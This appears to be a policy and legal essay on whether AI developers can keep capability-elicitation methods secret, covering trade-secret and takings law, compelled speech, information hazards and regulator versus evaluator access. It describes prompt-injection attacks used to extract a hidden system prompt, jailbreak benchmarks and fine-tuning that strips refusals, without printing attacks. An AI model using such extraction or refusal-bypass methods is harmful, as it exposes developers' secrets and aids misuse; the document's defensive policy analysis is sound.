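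A leak doesn't always end trade secret protection. The owner can still sue whoever stole the secret, but once the information is generally known, other people are free to use it. Employees can also take secrets with them when they leave, which owners may find hard to prove. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge found that xAI's complaint did not plausibly allege that OpenAI had knowingly taken or used secrets brought over by former xAI employees. xAI appealed in August, arguing that the judge had applied far too strict a standard, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

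### When users extract the prompt

The closest case about prompts ended without a ruling. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in Massachusetts in February 2025. It accused Pathway of dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs designed to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. It also alleged that Pathway posed as a medical provider in Florida to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025).

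In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged misappropriation. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, Pathway's position is that prompt injection through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering. OpenEvidence replied, in effect, that the prompt was an extremely valuable asset and that Pathway had obtained it by trickery. The alleged impersonation would matter because US law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. A user who signed up honestly and asked the model for its instructions would be harder to sue.

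OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in a separate suit against Doximity. Doximity had already asked the judge to dismiss that suit, and in November Doximity and another competitor accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to run a smear campaign, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. A third suit, against Veracity Health, ended in a settlement. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the Pathway case left the key issues unresolved, and discusses whether information that users can extract from a chatbot is "readily ascertainable".

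This uncertainty mostly affects products. Users can't extract a test prompt from a public chatbot if the developer never put it there.

### Parole scores that stayed secret

A New York case gives developers more encouragement. Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham University, asked the state's prison agency for information about COMPAS Re-entry, software that the parole board uses to score a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Rayner wanted the formulas, the comparison data and the cut-off points that turn a score into a "low", "medium" or "high" risk. The agency refused, and Judge Richard Platkin of a trial court in Albany upheld the refusal in *Matter of Rayner v New York State Dept. of Corr* (2023), ruling that all of it was a trade secret of equivant, the company that made the software.

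New York has no general statute that defines trade secrets, so its courts weigh six factors:

- how widely people outside the business know the information
- how many people inside the business know it
- how carefully the business guards it
- how valuable it is to the business and its competitors
- how much the business spent on developing it
- how easily others could properly acquire or duplicate it

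Equivant's lead statistician said in a sworn statement that employees had spent countless hours on the New York version of COMPAS and that the company restricted access to it. Rayner argued that equivant faced no real competition because it had not had to bid for the New York contract since the 1990s. Platkin answered that another vendor could use the formulas to offer the same service for much less, and cited a legal treatise saying that the advantage need only be "more than trivial". Rayner pointed out that equivant and the state had published details of other COMPAS versions. Platkin held that neither those publications nor general descriptions of the New York version revealed how that version worked internally.

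By the same reasoning, a developer could publish a general description of its scaffold and keep the code secret. That weakens any argument that one disclosure would end all of the developer's trade secret protection.

The cut-off points complicate the claim that mere numbers can't be trade secrets. But a competitor would need those numbers to reproduce equivant's product, whereas a token limit only describes the conditions of one test. *Rayner* is also a single trial-court ruling on a public-records request. The agency already had the records, so Platkin didn't have to decide whether the state could force a company to hand them over. He said any exception for the public interest in parole decisions would have to come from the legislature.

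### xAI's fight over training data

xAI's lawsuit against California is the closest case about compulsory publication by AI developers. A state law called AB 2013 requires them to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind their generative AI systems, covering 12 topics such as its sources, its size and whether it includes copyrighted work. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued three days before it took effect on 1 January 2026, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports.

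On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets. But he found xAI's claims too general and abstract (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). According to PPC Land, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, but never alleged that its own were unique or that its cleaning method was distinctive.

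To block an elicitation rule, a developer would likewise have to identify something in its own methods that competitors lack, then show that the required report would reveal it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, similarly distinguishes "nuts and bolts" details, which competitors can copy, from general facts. For example, a company can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

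California can also point to xAI's competitors. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing. If the state accepts those summaries as sufficient, xAI will have trouble showing that the law requires it to disclose anything valuable.

The case is still open. On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had published no ruling by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

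### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule can protect trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when Congress let the agency publish the data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

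The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Before October 1972, the law did not clearly guarantee secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee would be a taking. After September 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish its safety data and chose to apply anyway, so there was no taking. The 1978 rules allowed disclosure of test data but generally kept manufacturing processes confidential, much like disclosing a test's results but not a scaffold's code.

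*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) reached the opposite result. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could benefit public health. The federal appeals court for New England ruled for the companies because they had guarded their recipes for decades and the state offered them only permission to keep selling a lawful product in return.

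Outside a few extreme cases, courts weigh the economic damage to the owner, the nature and purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the information secret. Making a developer publish its token limit would do almost no damage, while making it publish the code of a commercial scaffold could do a lot. Preventing mass deaths is a weightier purpose than helping customers choose a chatbot, which is partly why Hattingh considers safety laws such as SB 53 more secure than AB 2013.

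The developer's expectations are harder to assess. Hattingh argues that xAI could not reasonably have assumed that no disclosure rules would follow, because AI regulation was so new when it built its datasets. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act now let developers redact trade secrets from public documents. A developer could argue that it relied on those clauses when it built its scaffold, as Monsanto relied on the promise in the 1972 law. The argument would be weaker than Monsanto's, because a right to redact certain documents is not a promise that the state will never change its rules. A state could reduce the risk by applying any new publication duty only to tests that start after the law passes.

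Even a developer that won a takings claim might not be able to block the law. In *Monsanto*, the Court left the pesticide law in place because the company could sue for compensation. But few states would want to pay market value for a frontier developer's scaffold, so the risk of owing compensation might deter them from requiring disclosure.

### The Oregon drug-price case

The Supreme Court may soon revisit these questions. Oregon requires drug companies to report why they raised certain prices, and the state can publish trade secrets from the reports if it decides this is in the public interest. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in August 2025, and PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says the panel reasoned that companies in a "highly regulated" industry can't reasonably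 expect to keep their secrets, and argues that this reasoning conflicts with *Philip Morris*.

PhRMA, which lost in the Ninth Circuit, describes the ruling as extreme. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority that there was no taking. According to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, he gave a narrower reason, which was that Oregon's trade-secret laws have long included a public-interest exception. PhRMA challenged the law as a whole before Oregon had published any trade secrets, so a company could still challenge a specific publication.

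It isn't clear that the ruling would apply to AI developers in the same way. They have far fewer rules to follow than drug companies, so a court might not call their industry highly regulated. On 22 June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its opinion on whether to take the case. *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026), by a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes Oregon's law, cites an estimate that the Court eventually takes 70–75% of the cases in which it asks for the government's opinion.

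### The compelled-speech argument

Developers can also argue that a disclosure rule violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. This argument doesn't depend on having a trade secret, so it could threaten even a duty to publish token limits. US courts usually examine compelled speech strictly but are more lenient with commercial speech. Under one test, *Zauderer*, the government can generally require companies to state purely factual and uncontroversial information. Under a more demanding test, *Central Hudson*, it must show that a rule directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

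Bernal decided that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps customers choose between AI models, and applied the *Central Hudson* test. The First Amendment challenge under that test was xAI's best argument, according to extracts from the order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on it, but to have the law suspended, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and it didn't. xAI could still show, for example, that dataset summaries are of little use to customers.

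An elicitation rule fits this reasoning less well because it would mainly protect against hacking and biological weapons, which threaten people who may never buy the model. A court could still treat the information as commercial, since banks and hospitals will want to know what a model can do before they install it. If a court applied the strictest test instead, the state could cite a strong interest, but it would have to show that the rule was the least restrictive way to serve that interest.

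It also matters whether a rule requires facts, such as token limits and attempt counts, or explanations. Oregon's law requires a narrative explanation of all the major factors behind a price rise, and PhRMA objects that this forces companies to justify their business judgements. A rule requiring a developer to explain why it stopped testing would be closer to Oregon's law than one requiring a date, a number or a copy of the stopping rule.

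New York might face less favorable precedents than California. PhRMA cites a 1996 milk-labeling case in which the appeals court that covers New York ruled that consumer concern alone is not a substantial public interest. A state that cited the risk of catastrophe would be relying on more than consumer concern. However, Sokhansanj warns that if xAI's broadest free-speech arguments succeeded, they would cast doubt on SB 53, the RAISE Act and many ordinary disclosure rules for finance, health and the environment.

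### Why a confidential report is different

Publication destroys a trade secret, but a confidential report to a regulator leaves it intact. In *Rayner*, the prison agency had hundreds of pages about COMPAS, yet the formulas were still secret. A developer that gives its scaffold to an office with a legal duty of confidentiality loses little economic value, so it has a much weaker takings claim. Sokhansanj adds that redaction rights similarly reduce the risk.

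Confidential reporting may also make it easier for a state to defend its law against a free-speech challenge. According to PPC Land, Bernal distinguished laws that make companies speak directly to the public from laws that make them report to the government, and said that the first kind generally faces the strictest test unless the speech is commercial. However, a developer could point to the confidential option to argue that compulsory publication goes further than necessary. Hattingh notes that reports to regulators might serve part of the public interest in training data, which would support that argument.

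Under *Monsanto*, a clear promise of secrecy gives companies a reasonable expectation that the government will keep it. If a state promised to keep every test record secret and later published the scaffolds, it might have to pay compensation. The Court also found that the pesticide agency could owe compensation for using one company's data to assess competitors' applications, even without publishing the data. An AI regulator that promised not to use one developer's scaffold to test another developer's model could therefore face a claim if it did so.

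### What competitors would gain

Developers' best argument is that competitors would copy methods that were expensive to develop. xAI complained that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The concern is reasonable for elicitation, because techniques that bring out a dangerous capability in a test can also improve a commercial agent. Other intellectual property protection for AI is also relatively limited, which attorneys cite as one reason for the rise in trade-secret suits, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. If competitors could copy every new elicitation method for free, developers might invest less in finding them.

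Developers can disclose how much effort they put into eliciting capabilities without revealing their methods. If Developer B in the earlier example reports that it spent 900 hours and tried 14 versions of its method, a competitor learns that the work was thorough but not how to repeat it. The same is true of most of the summary statistics that readers need to judge a test.

Developers can answer that competitors combine small clues. A token budget, a list of tools and a table of ablations might together show that note-taking produced most of the gain, which would tell a competitor where to invest. This is probably true of detailed ablation tables. But Hattingh argues that xAI would have to show more than that a disclosure provides clues to a secret to win its most aggressive takings claim. A developer could also avoid naming the technique in the public version by labeling its row "scaffold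 change 3", so the clues are a better reason to word the disclosure carefully than to leave out the scores.

### How strong the claim is for each item

These grades apply only if the developer has kept the information private. The third column covers only orders to publish, because an order to disclose confidentially would probably be lawful for every item.

| Item | Trade-secret claim | Could a state require publication? | What no court has decided |
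|---|---|---|---|
| Custom scaffold code, also in a product | Strong | Perhaps only with compensation | How much of it users may lawfully reconstruct |
| Custom scaffold code, only for tests | Fairly strong | Perhaps only with compensation | Whether a testing tool has enough economic value |
| Fine-tuning data and detailed method | Strong | Perhaps only with compensation | Whether a general description would reveal the secret |
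| Full prompts | Uncertain | Uncertain | Whether extracting a prompt from a public chatbot is a proper means |
| Detailed log of dropped approaches | Uncertain | Uncertain | How much failed elicitation attempts are worth to a competitor |
| List of standard tools | Weak | Probably | Whether an unusual selection could qualify |
| Inference budget and attempt count | Weak | Probably | Whether efficiency figures for an unreleased model could qualify |
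| Staff hours | Very weak | Probably | Whether a court would ever treat such a figure as secret |

A Supreme Court ruling for the drug companies could change the third column. A takings ruling would mainly strengthen developers' position on code, data and methods. A broad ruling on compelled speech could also cover token limits and staff hours, because that argument doesn't depend on whether the information is secret.

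## Would publishing elicitation methods help attackers?

Some elicitation methods would help attackers, but most of the details that readers need to judge a test would not. A criminal gains almost nothing from learning that a test allowed 50 million tokens and ten attempts per task. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals could be very useful to a criminal, as could a set of training examples about weapons. Publishing such material poses an information hazard, which is a risk of harm from spreading true information. This objection to disclosure is separate from the one about commercial secrecy, because a method can be useless to a competitor and still help a criminal.

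### How a tester's method could become an attacker's

Testers who elicit a dangerous capability do what a misuser would like to do. They get past the model's refusals, give it tools and look for a setup in which it completes the task. Anyone who reads a full account of that setup can try to copy it.

How well a copied method works depends on the attacker's access to the model. A customer of a hosted model can reuse a prompt or a scaffold, but usually can't switch off the company's filters or retrain the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do both. McCaslin and colleagues think moderately skilled attackers could use many elicitation techniques, especially when the weights are public.

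Security researchers have long asked whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can do anything with it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. For most elicitation methods, a state's hacking unit is probably above that zone and someone who can't run a program is below it. A small criminal group with one competent programmer may be inside it.

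Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing code, rather than just a description of a method, especially helps less capable attackers, because capable ones can rebuild the code from the description. This difference has probably shrunk since 2020, because unskilled readers can now ask AI coding agents to turn a description into code. These agents also make it easier to find a method without a published description.

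The risk of publishing a method also depends on the test result. In the running example, the tester's method got the model into five of 100 practice computers, so a hacker who copied it would gain little, whereas a method that got the model into 80 would be worth copying. Outsiders most need to check claims that a model can't do something, and the methods behind those claims are less useful to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, reports that some experts want more openness when a developer makes such a claim. But a method that fails today may work on next year's model, and if the testers stopped too early, an attacker could continue their work.

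### Sorting the details by hazard

The grades in this table are rough judgements, ordered from the least hazardous detail to the most.

| Detail | Hazard if published | Safer public version |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt counts, sampling settings, inference budget | Negligible | Not needed |
| Staff time, rule for stopping | Negligible | Not needed |
| Ordinary prompts, such as advice to plan ahead | Low | Not needed |
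| Model version and active safeguards | Low, unless they point to a weakness that nobody has fixed | The version and safeguards, without the weakness |
| Dropped approaches | Low for a general list | Names and scores, without code |
| Checks on failed runs | Low for counts, but transcripts may contain harmful answers | Number of failures by cause |
| Scaffold and tools | Low for a public scaffold; possibly serious for code built to attack real systems | General description, with the score in a second scaffold |
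| Fine-tuning that removes refusals | Serious if the weights are public; much lower if users can't retrain the model | Amount of data and computing power; scores before and after |
| Prompts that defeat refusals | Serious | Number tried, hours spent and remaining refusals |
| Fine-tuning data on weapons | Very serious | Amount and general subject |

Even a harmless number can attract malicious people, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an attention hazard. For example, a report that a successful break-in costs $200 in computing might persuade a criminal that it is worth trying. But the UK's AISI, a government body that specialises in these risks, published token curves and costs per run for hacking tasks in March 2026, so it evidently thought them safe to release.

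### What expert guidance would withhold

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It says that companies and countries may want to warn each other when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. It also says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, "rather than just testing them, could be sensitive to share". This supports care in publishing detailed methods, but it is one cautious sentence that lists no methods, so it gives little guidance on which details a law should exempt from disclosure.

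The Frontier Model Forum would share details of scaffolding and fine-tuning only within trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It would share specific vulnerabilities and training data with fewer parties, such as the developer and relevant agencies. The public could still learn how many hours the testers spent and which general approaches they used, such as giving the model tools.

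This guidance covers only biology, and it reflects the views of companies that would have to make the disclosures. According to a footnote, many experts want elicitation methods to be public, and the Forum restricted them for lack of consensus. Even so, the guidance's public tier could include most of the summary statistics a reader needs.

McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave some information out of a model report, such as detailed help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons or with critical steps of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens. They would also let developers omit methods that would help attackers undermine safeguards, provided at least one third party has seen them. Token limits and attempt counts fit none of these descriptions.

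Their sample test question shows that readers can learn how demanding a task is from a redacted question without learning how to do it. The redactions hide the pathogen, the property to enhance and the steps of the answer, but leave the form of the question, the laboratory equipment the model may assume is available, the approximate length of the missing passages and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

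Which details are sensitive depends on the kind of document. The numbers in an elicitation disclosure are usually safe to publish. For risk models, however, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested a model's structure is often more useful to share than its numerical values, which may be more sensitive.

### A benchmark that hides its prompts

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested eight models with public weights. Known jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The team published overall results for each model, the scoring rubric and the graders' error rates, but withheld the attacks' names, prompts, reusable templates, code and detailed settings.

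Maple and colleagues argue against publishing the attacks they collected because doing so would make misuse easier and would let developers train their models to pass the test. They treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. All the attacks came from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find many of them elsewhere. But a tested collection with working code would save that attacker a lot of effort.

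The team also withheld each model's results by type of harm. The immediate reason was accuracy, since the automated graders made too many errors and the team had only 24 starting prompts for each type. That is a good reason to delay a result, but it is unrelated to the risk of helping attackers, and a developer should keep the two explanations separate.

In this case, secrecy made one of the results harder to explain. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Grading errors could also explain the result. Readers who can't see the prompts or the responses can't help work out which explanation is right. MLCommons keeps the full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one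 member organisation has reviewed the attacks.

### The case for publishing more

Supporters of openness argue that attackers will find the methods anyway. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. Two master's students replicated it and published their version, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a decision to publish should consider all potential attackers, not just the most capable. They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A legal mandate makes that decision for every developer it covers, so a legislator has even less reason than a single laboratory to accept that excuse.

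Publication also helps defenders. A developer that reads about a better scaffold can rerun its own tests and may find a capability it had missed. But large developers could get the same details through a trusted network, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect well-funded technology companies to discover many defensive insights themselves. Publication is most useful to people outside the network, such as academics, small evaluators and developers in excluded countries.

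The better argument for openness is that secrecy can hide weak testing. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. It cites Anthropic's April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, for which outside institutes published their own evaluations but key sections of the company's risk report remained redacted. Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage protects the public or hides a few days of testing with a poor scaffold.

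Outside checks of alignment research are already rare, even when nobody claims that publishing it would be hazardous. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, audit or external attack on its main claim. One person coded the papers, so the result is only indicative. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for deciding information-hazard claims, which seems sensible when the developer making the claim also benefits from not publishing.

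### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute over H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Two teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The US government asked its biosecurity advisory board whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should print the papers. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that in December 2011 all 23 members voted in favor of removing key details. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board thought the possible benefits, such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds, didn't justify the risk of misuse.

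The journals and researchers agreed, although the board had no legal power over them. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them. In March 2012 the board changed its mind about revised versions of the papers, voting unanimously to publish one in full and 12–6 to publish the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

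Holtcamp reports that the board had come to see the research as less dangerous than it first appeared. Ken Berns, a board member, also gave a practical reason, saying that "they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job.

Redaction should be easier for elicitation methods than for the flu papers. Flu researchers and health officials in many countries had a use for the details of how to make the virus spread, while a developer's full elicitation method matters mainly to regulators, evaluators and other developers. The EU already has an office that receives such reports in confidence. A model report can also state its main finding without the full method, whereas the details about spread were a large part of the flu papers' value.

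In other ways the comparison understates the danger. Acting on the flu papers took a laboratory, the virus and considerable skill, whereas anyone with access to the model can use a working prompt. Turning the model's answer into a biological weapon would still take laboratory work.

### Delayed disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish later. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this tends to favour defenders because the maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and the software can update itself over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret permanently offers little protection.

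*The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of rules on disclosing cyber risks in Chile, followed a version of this practice. It released its software and enough material to reproduce its overall findings. It withheld its findings about individual operators, which attackers could use as a list of targets, until coordinated disclosure ends.

Fixing first and publishing later suits a specific weakness in a hosted AI model. SecureBio found weak refusals in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. Once OpenAI had corrected them, SecureBio could describe the problem without exposing the updated model. The Frontier Model Forum would also allow wider sharing of a vulnerability once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months.

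The comparison doesn't hold for open-weight models because, as Maple and colleagues note, nobody can centrally patch them. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closer parallel from 2003, when a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Delaying publication by a year would have left most of those locks in place, and a similar delay would leave downloaded copies of a model just as exposed.

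Many elicitation methods don't exploit a flaw. A scaffold that keeps good notes makes a model better at hacking because it makes the model better at long tasks in general, so the developer has nothing to patch. The same scaffold may work with several companies' models, so warning one company wouldn't protect the others.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication helps security less in AI than in software. Their examples are faked voices and false news, which exploit social habits that are hard to change. Hacking with AI is a partial exception, because its targets are often programs that someone can repair. Their conclusion fits biology better, where a defence may take years to develop or may not exist.

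### When publication spoils the test

Publishing the test itself can make it less reliable, even if no attacker reads it. Questions and answers on the internet can enter the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Testers can mark their files with a distinctive string of characters to help detect this, but ISED warns that it is hard to keep any public material out of training data.

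A model that has memorised the answers to a dangerous capability test will look more dangerous than it is, whereas a model trained on the prompts from a refusal test will look safer. In the first case, the developer may then dismiss a real warning as memorisation.

The usual remedy is to keep some test items private. MLCommons' general safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. ISED suggests comparing a model's scores on public and private items. Suppose testers publish 20 of their 100 hacking tasks, chosen at random, and a later model solves 12 of those (60%) but only 24 of the 80 private ones (30%). The 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 24 points, so it is reasonable to suspect memorisation.

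Evaluators still disagree about how many test items to withhold. ISED favours withholding a large proportion, because developers can use released items to generate similar ones for training. But contamination is no reason for a developer to hide its elicitation settings. A token limit contains no answers, and if a prompt includes worked examples from the test, the developer can remove them and publish the rest.

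### When a summary, redaction or delay is enough

When readers need to know how much the testers did but not exactly what they did, publishing a summary removes nearly all the risk of helping attackers. For example, the developer can publish how often the model refused before and after the testers tried to get past its refusals, and keep the prompts that worked private.

Redaction works when the dangerous part can be cleanly separated from the rest and a skilled reader can't reconstruct it. ISED advises evaluators to consider what people could infer from the details they share. The developer should say what kind of material it removed and why, and give the full version to someone able to judge it. The flu dispute suggests setting up a way to share the full version before anyone needs it.

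Delaying publication helps only if publishing the method will become less dangerous in the meantime. With a hosted model, the developer can use the delay to fix the weakness or retire the model, and a fixed publication date would prevent the method from being kept secret indefinitely. With a model whose weights are public, a sensitive method may have to stay private until defences outside the model improve, which could take much longer than 12 months.

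Some evidence may be too dangerous to share even in confidential review. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let researchers mention results that rest on such evidence, but not use them to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. They wrote the rule for a scientific conference, but a regulator could apply it to model reports. Under that rule, a developer that can't show anyone how it tested for weapons capabilities could still publish a low score, but would need other evidence to justify the release.

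## Who should see what: the public, a regulator or an independent evaluator?

Developers should publish most elicitation details. They should give the few that are dangerous or commercially valuable to a regulator and to an independent evaluator, who then publishes an opinion on them. None of these audiences can assess elicitation alone, because the public can't see enough of the method, regulators have too few people to judge it, and evaluators depend on developers for access.

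### One flawed test under three designs

Suppose a developer reports a low score on hacking tasks. Its testers used prompts, two of which get past the model's refusals. They also used a scaffold that shares code with the company's commercial coding agent and a fine-tuning recipe built on 2,000 hacking requests with helpful answers.

The testers missed faults in the prompts, the scaffold and the fine-tuning data. The prompts tell the model to stop if its first scan of a network finds nothing. The scaffold cuts off long outputs, so most of the scan never reaches the model. The answers in the fine-tuning data are only a paragraph long, which teaches the model to reply briefly when it should work through the task.

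| | Publish everything that is safe | Give full details only to a regulator | Publish a summary and have an evaluator attest to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Public, except the two that defeat refusals | Regulator sees all of them | Evaluator sees all of them; public learns how many the testers tried |
| Scaffold | Public gets a description and the score in a second scaffold | Regulator sees the code | Evaluator sees the code; public gets its opinion |
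| Fine-tuning recipe | Public gets the amount of data and the scores before and after | Regulator sees the data | Evaluator sees the data; public gets its opinion |
| Who could spot the faults | Any reader could spot the bad instruction; the scaffold's fault might show up as a gap between two scores; the recipe's fault would probably stay hidden | A skilled official with enough time could spot all three | The evaluator could spot all three if the developer shared everything |
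| What could happen next | Public criticism, or a retest by outsiders | In the EU, an official retest, restrictions or a fine | A better test before release, or a critical public statement |

### The case for public reports

One reason to make reports public is that nobody can predict which outsider will notice a fault. On CORE-Bench, an outside researcher showed how much the team's own scaffold had held Claude Opus 4.5 back. Public reports also allow comparison. Reed and colleagues could grade three developers against one checklist only because all three had published something. McCaslin and colleagues add that good reports help governments avoid both too much caution and too little.

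People can also use public reports to judge the regulator. If a report shows that a developer limited its model to 2 million tokens on tasks that take an expert ten hours, and the regulator does nothing, journalists and legislators can ask why. They can't tell whether any official has read a figure that appears only in a confidential file.

The main weakness of public reports is that they can contain very little detail. A developer can probably comply with SB 53 by publishing a paragraph. Even a detailed report would leave out the scaffold code and the fine-tuning data, where two of the three faults lie. A reader who suspected a problem could criticise the developer but couldn't force it to respond.

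### What a regulator could do with the full details

A developer can give a regulator all three items in full, because confidential reporting preserves most of the information's commercial value and keeps it from attackers. A regulator with reports from several companies can notice when one allows its model a tenth of the tokens its competitors allow. In the EU, the regulator can also act on what it finds, which journalists and evaluators cannot do.

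All this takes staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026. A year earlier, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the AI Act. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they praised the existing staff but said that constant deadlines left nobody to track developments at the frontier. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

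Thirty-six people are probably enough for the AI Office to read everything it receives, but with its other duties it could rerun only a selection of the tests. Suppose 15 companies each release three models a year and run six dangerous capability tests on each model, or 270 tests in all. If an official needs two days to read the full account of a test, two or three full-time staff could read them all. If officials instead spent as long on each test as the two engineers in the running example, who worked for ten days, the office would need about 25 people for this work.

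The American states are much further behind. New York's office hired its first full-time employee in September 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, which is very different work from judging AI tests. More staff would help little at first, because both offices are entitled only to summaries.

Regulators also need staff who can recognise a bad scaffold. The Code's chairs pointed to the UK's AISI, which has no regulation to enforce but has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking out candidates, paying them well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly. But hiring from industry increases the risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to favour the companies they oversee, because some will be judging former colleagues or hoping to return to industry.

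Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect, and California's public-records exemption and the EU's confidentiality rules limit what outsiders can learn about these offices' work. Companies can also mislead a regulator. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, even though drug companies face far stricter oversight than AI developers.

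A leak from a regulator could be worse than a leak from one company if the regulator held every developer's best scaffold and fine-tuning data on weapons. Holding all of that material would also make it an obvious target for spies. Officials could reduce this risk by inspecting the most dangerous material on the developers' own systems and keeping only their notes.

### Attestation under STREAM

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive information without losing credit if its model report confirms that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party provides an attestation about it. An attestation is a signed public statement in which the independent party says that it has seen the withheld details and what it concludes from them. A developer that only writes "details withheld for security reasons" gets no credit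 for those details.

The rule covers any information a developer reasonably believes it would be wrong to publish, including cases STREAM doesn't list. In the example above, the developer could omit the two prompts that defeat refusals from its report and still earn full credit for describing its elicitation.

STREAM is less clear about what an attestation has to establish. One footnote allows a developer to omit methods for undermining safeguards if it has "shared" them with a third party. Another calls for attestations of "elicitation rigor" when only sensitive details could show that the work was thorough. An evaluator could truthfully confirm that it received the scaffold code without noticing that the code cuts off long outputs. A law that relied on attestation should therefore require the evaluator to assess the quality of the elicitation as well as confirm that it has the files.

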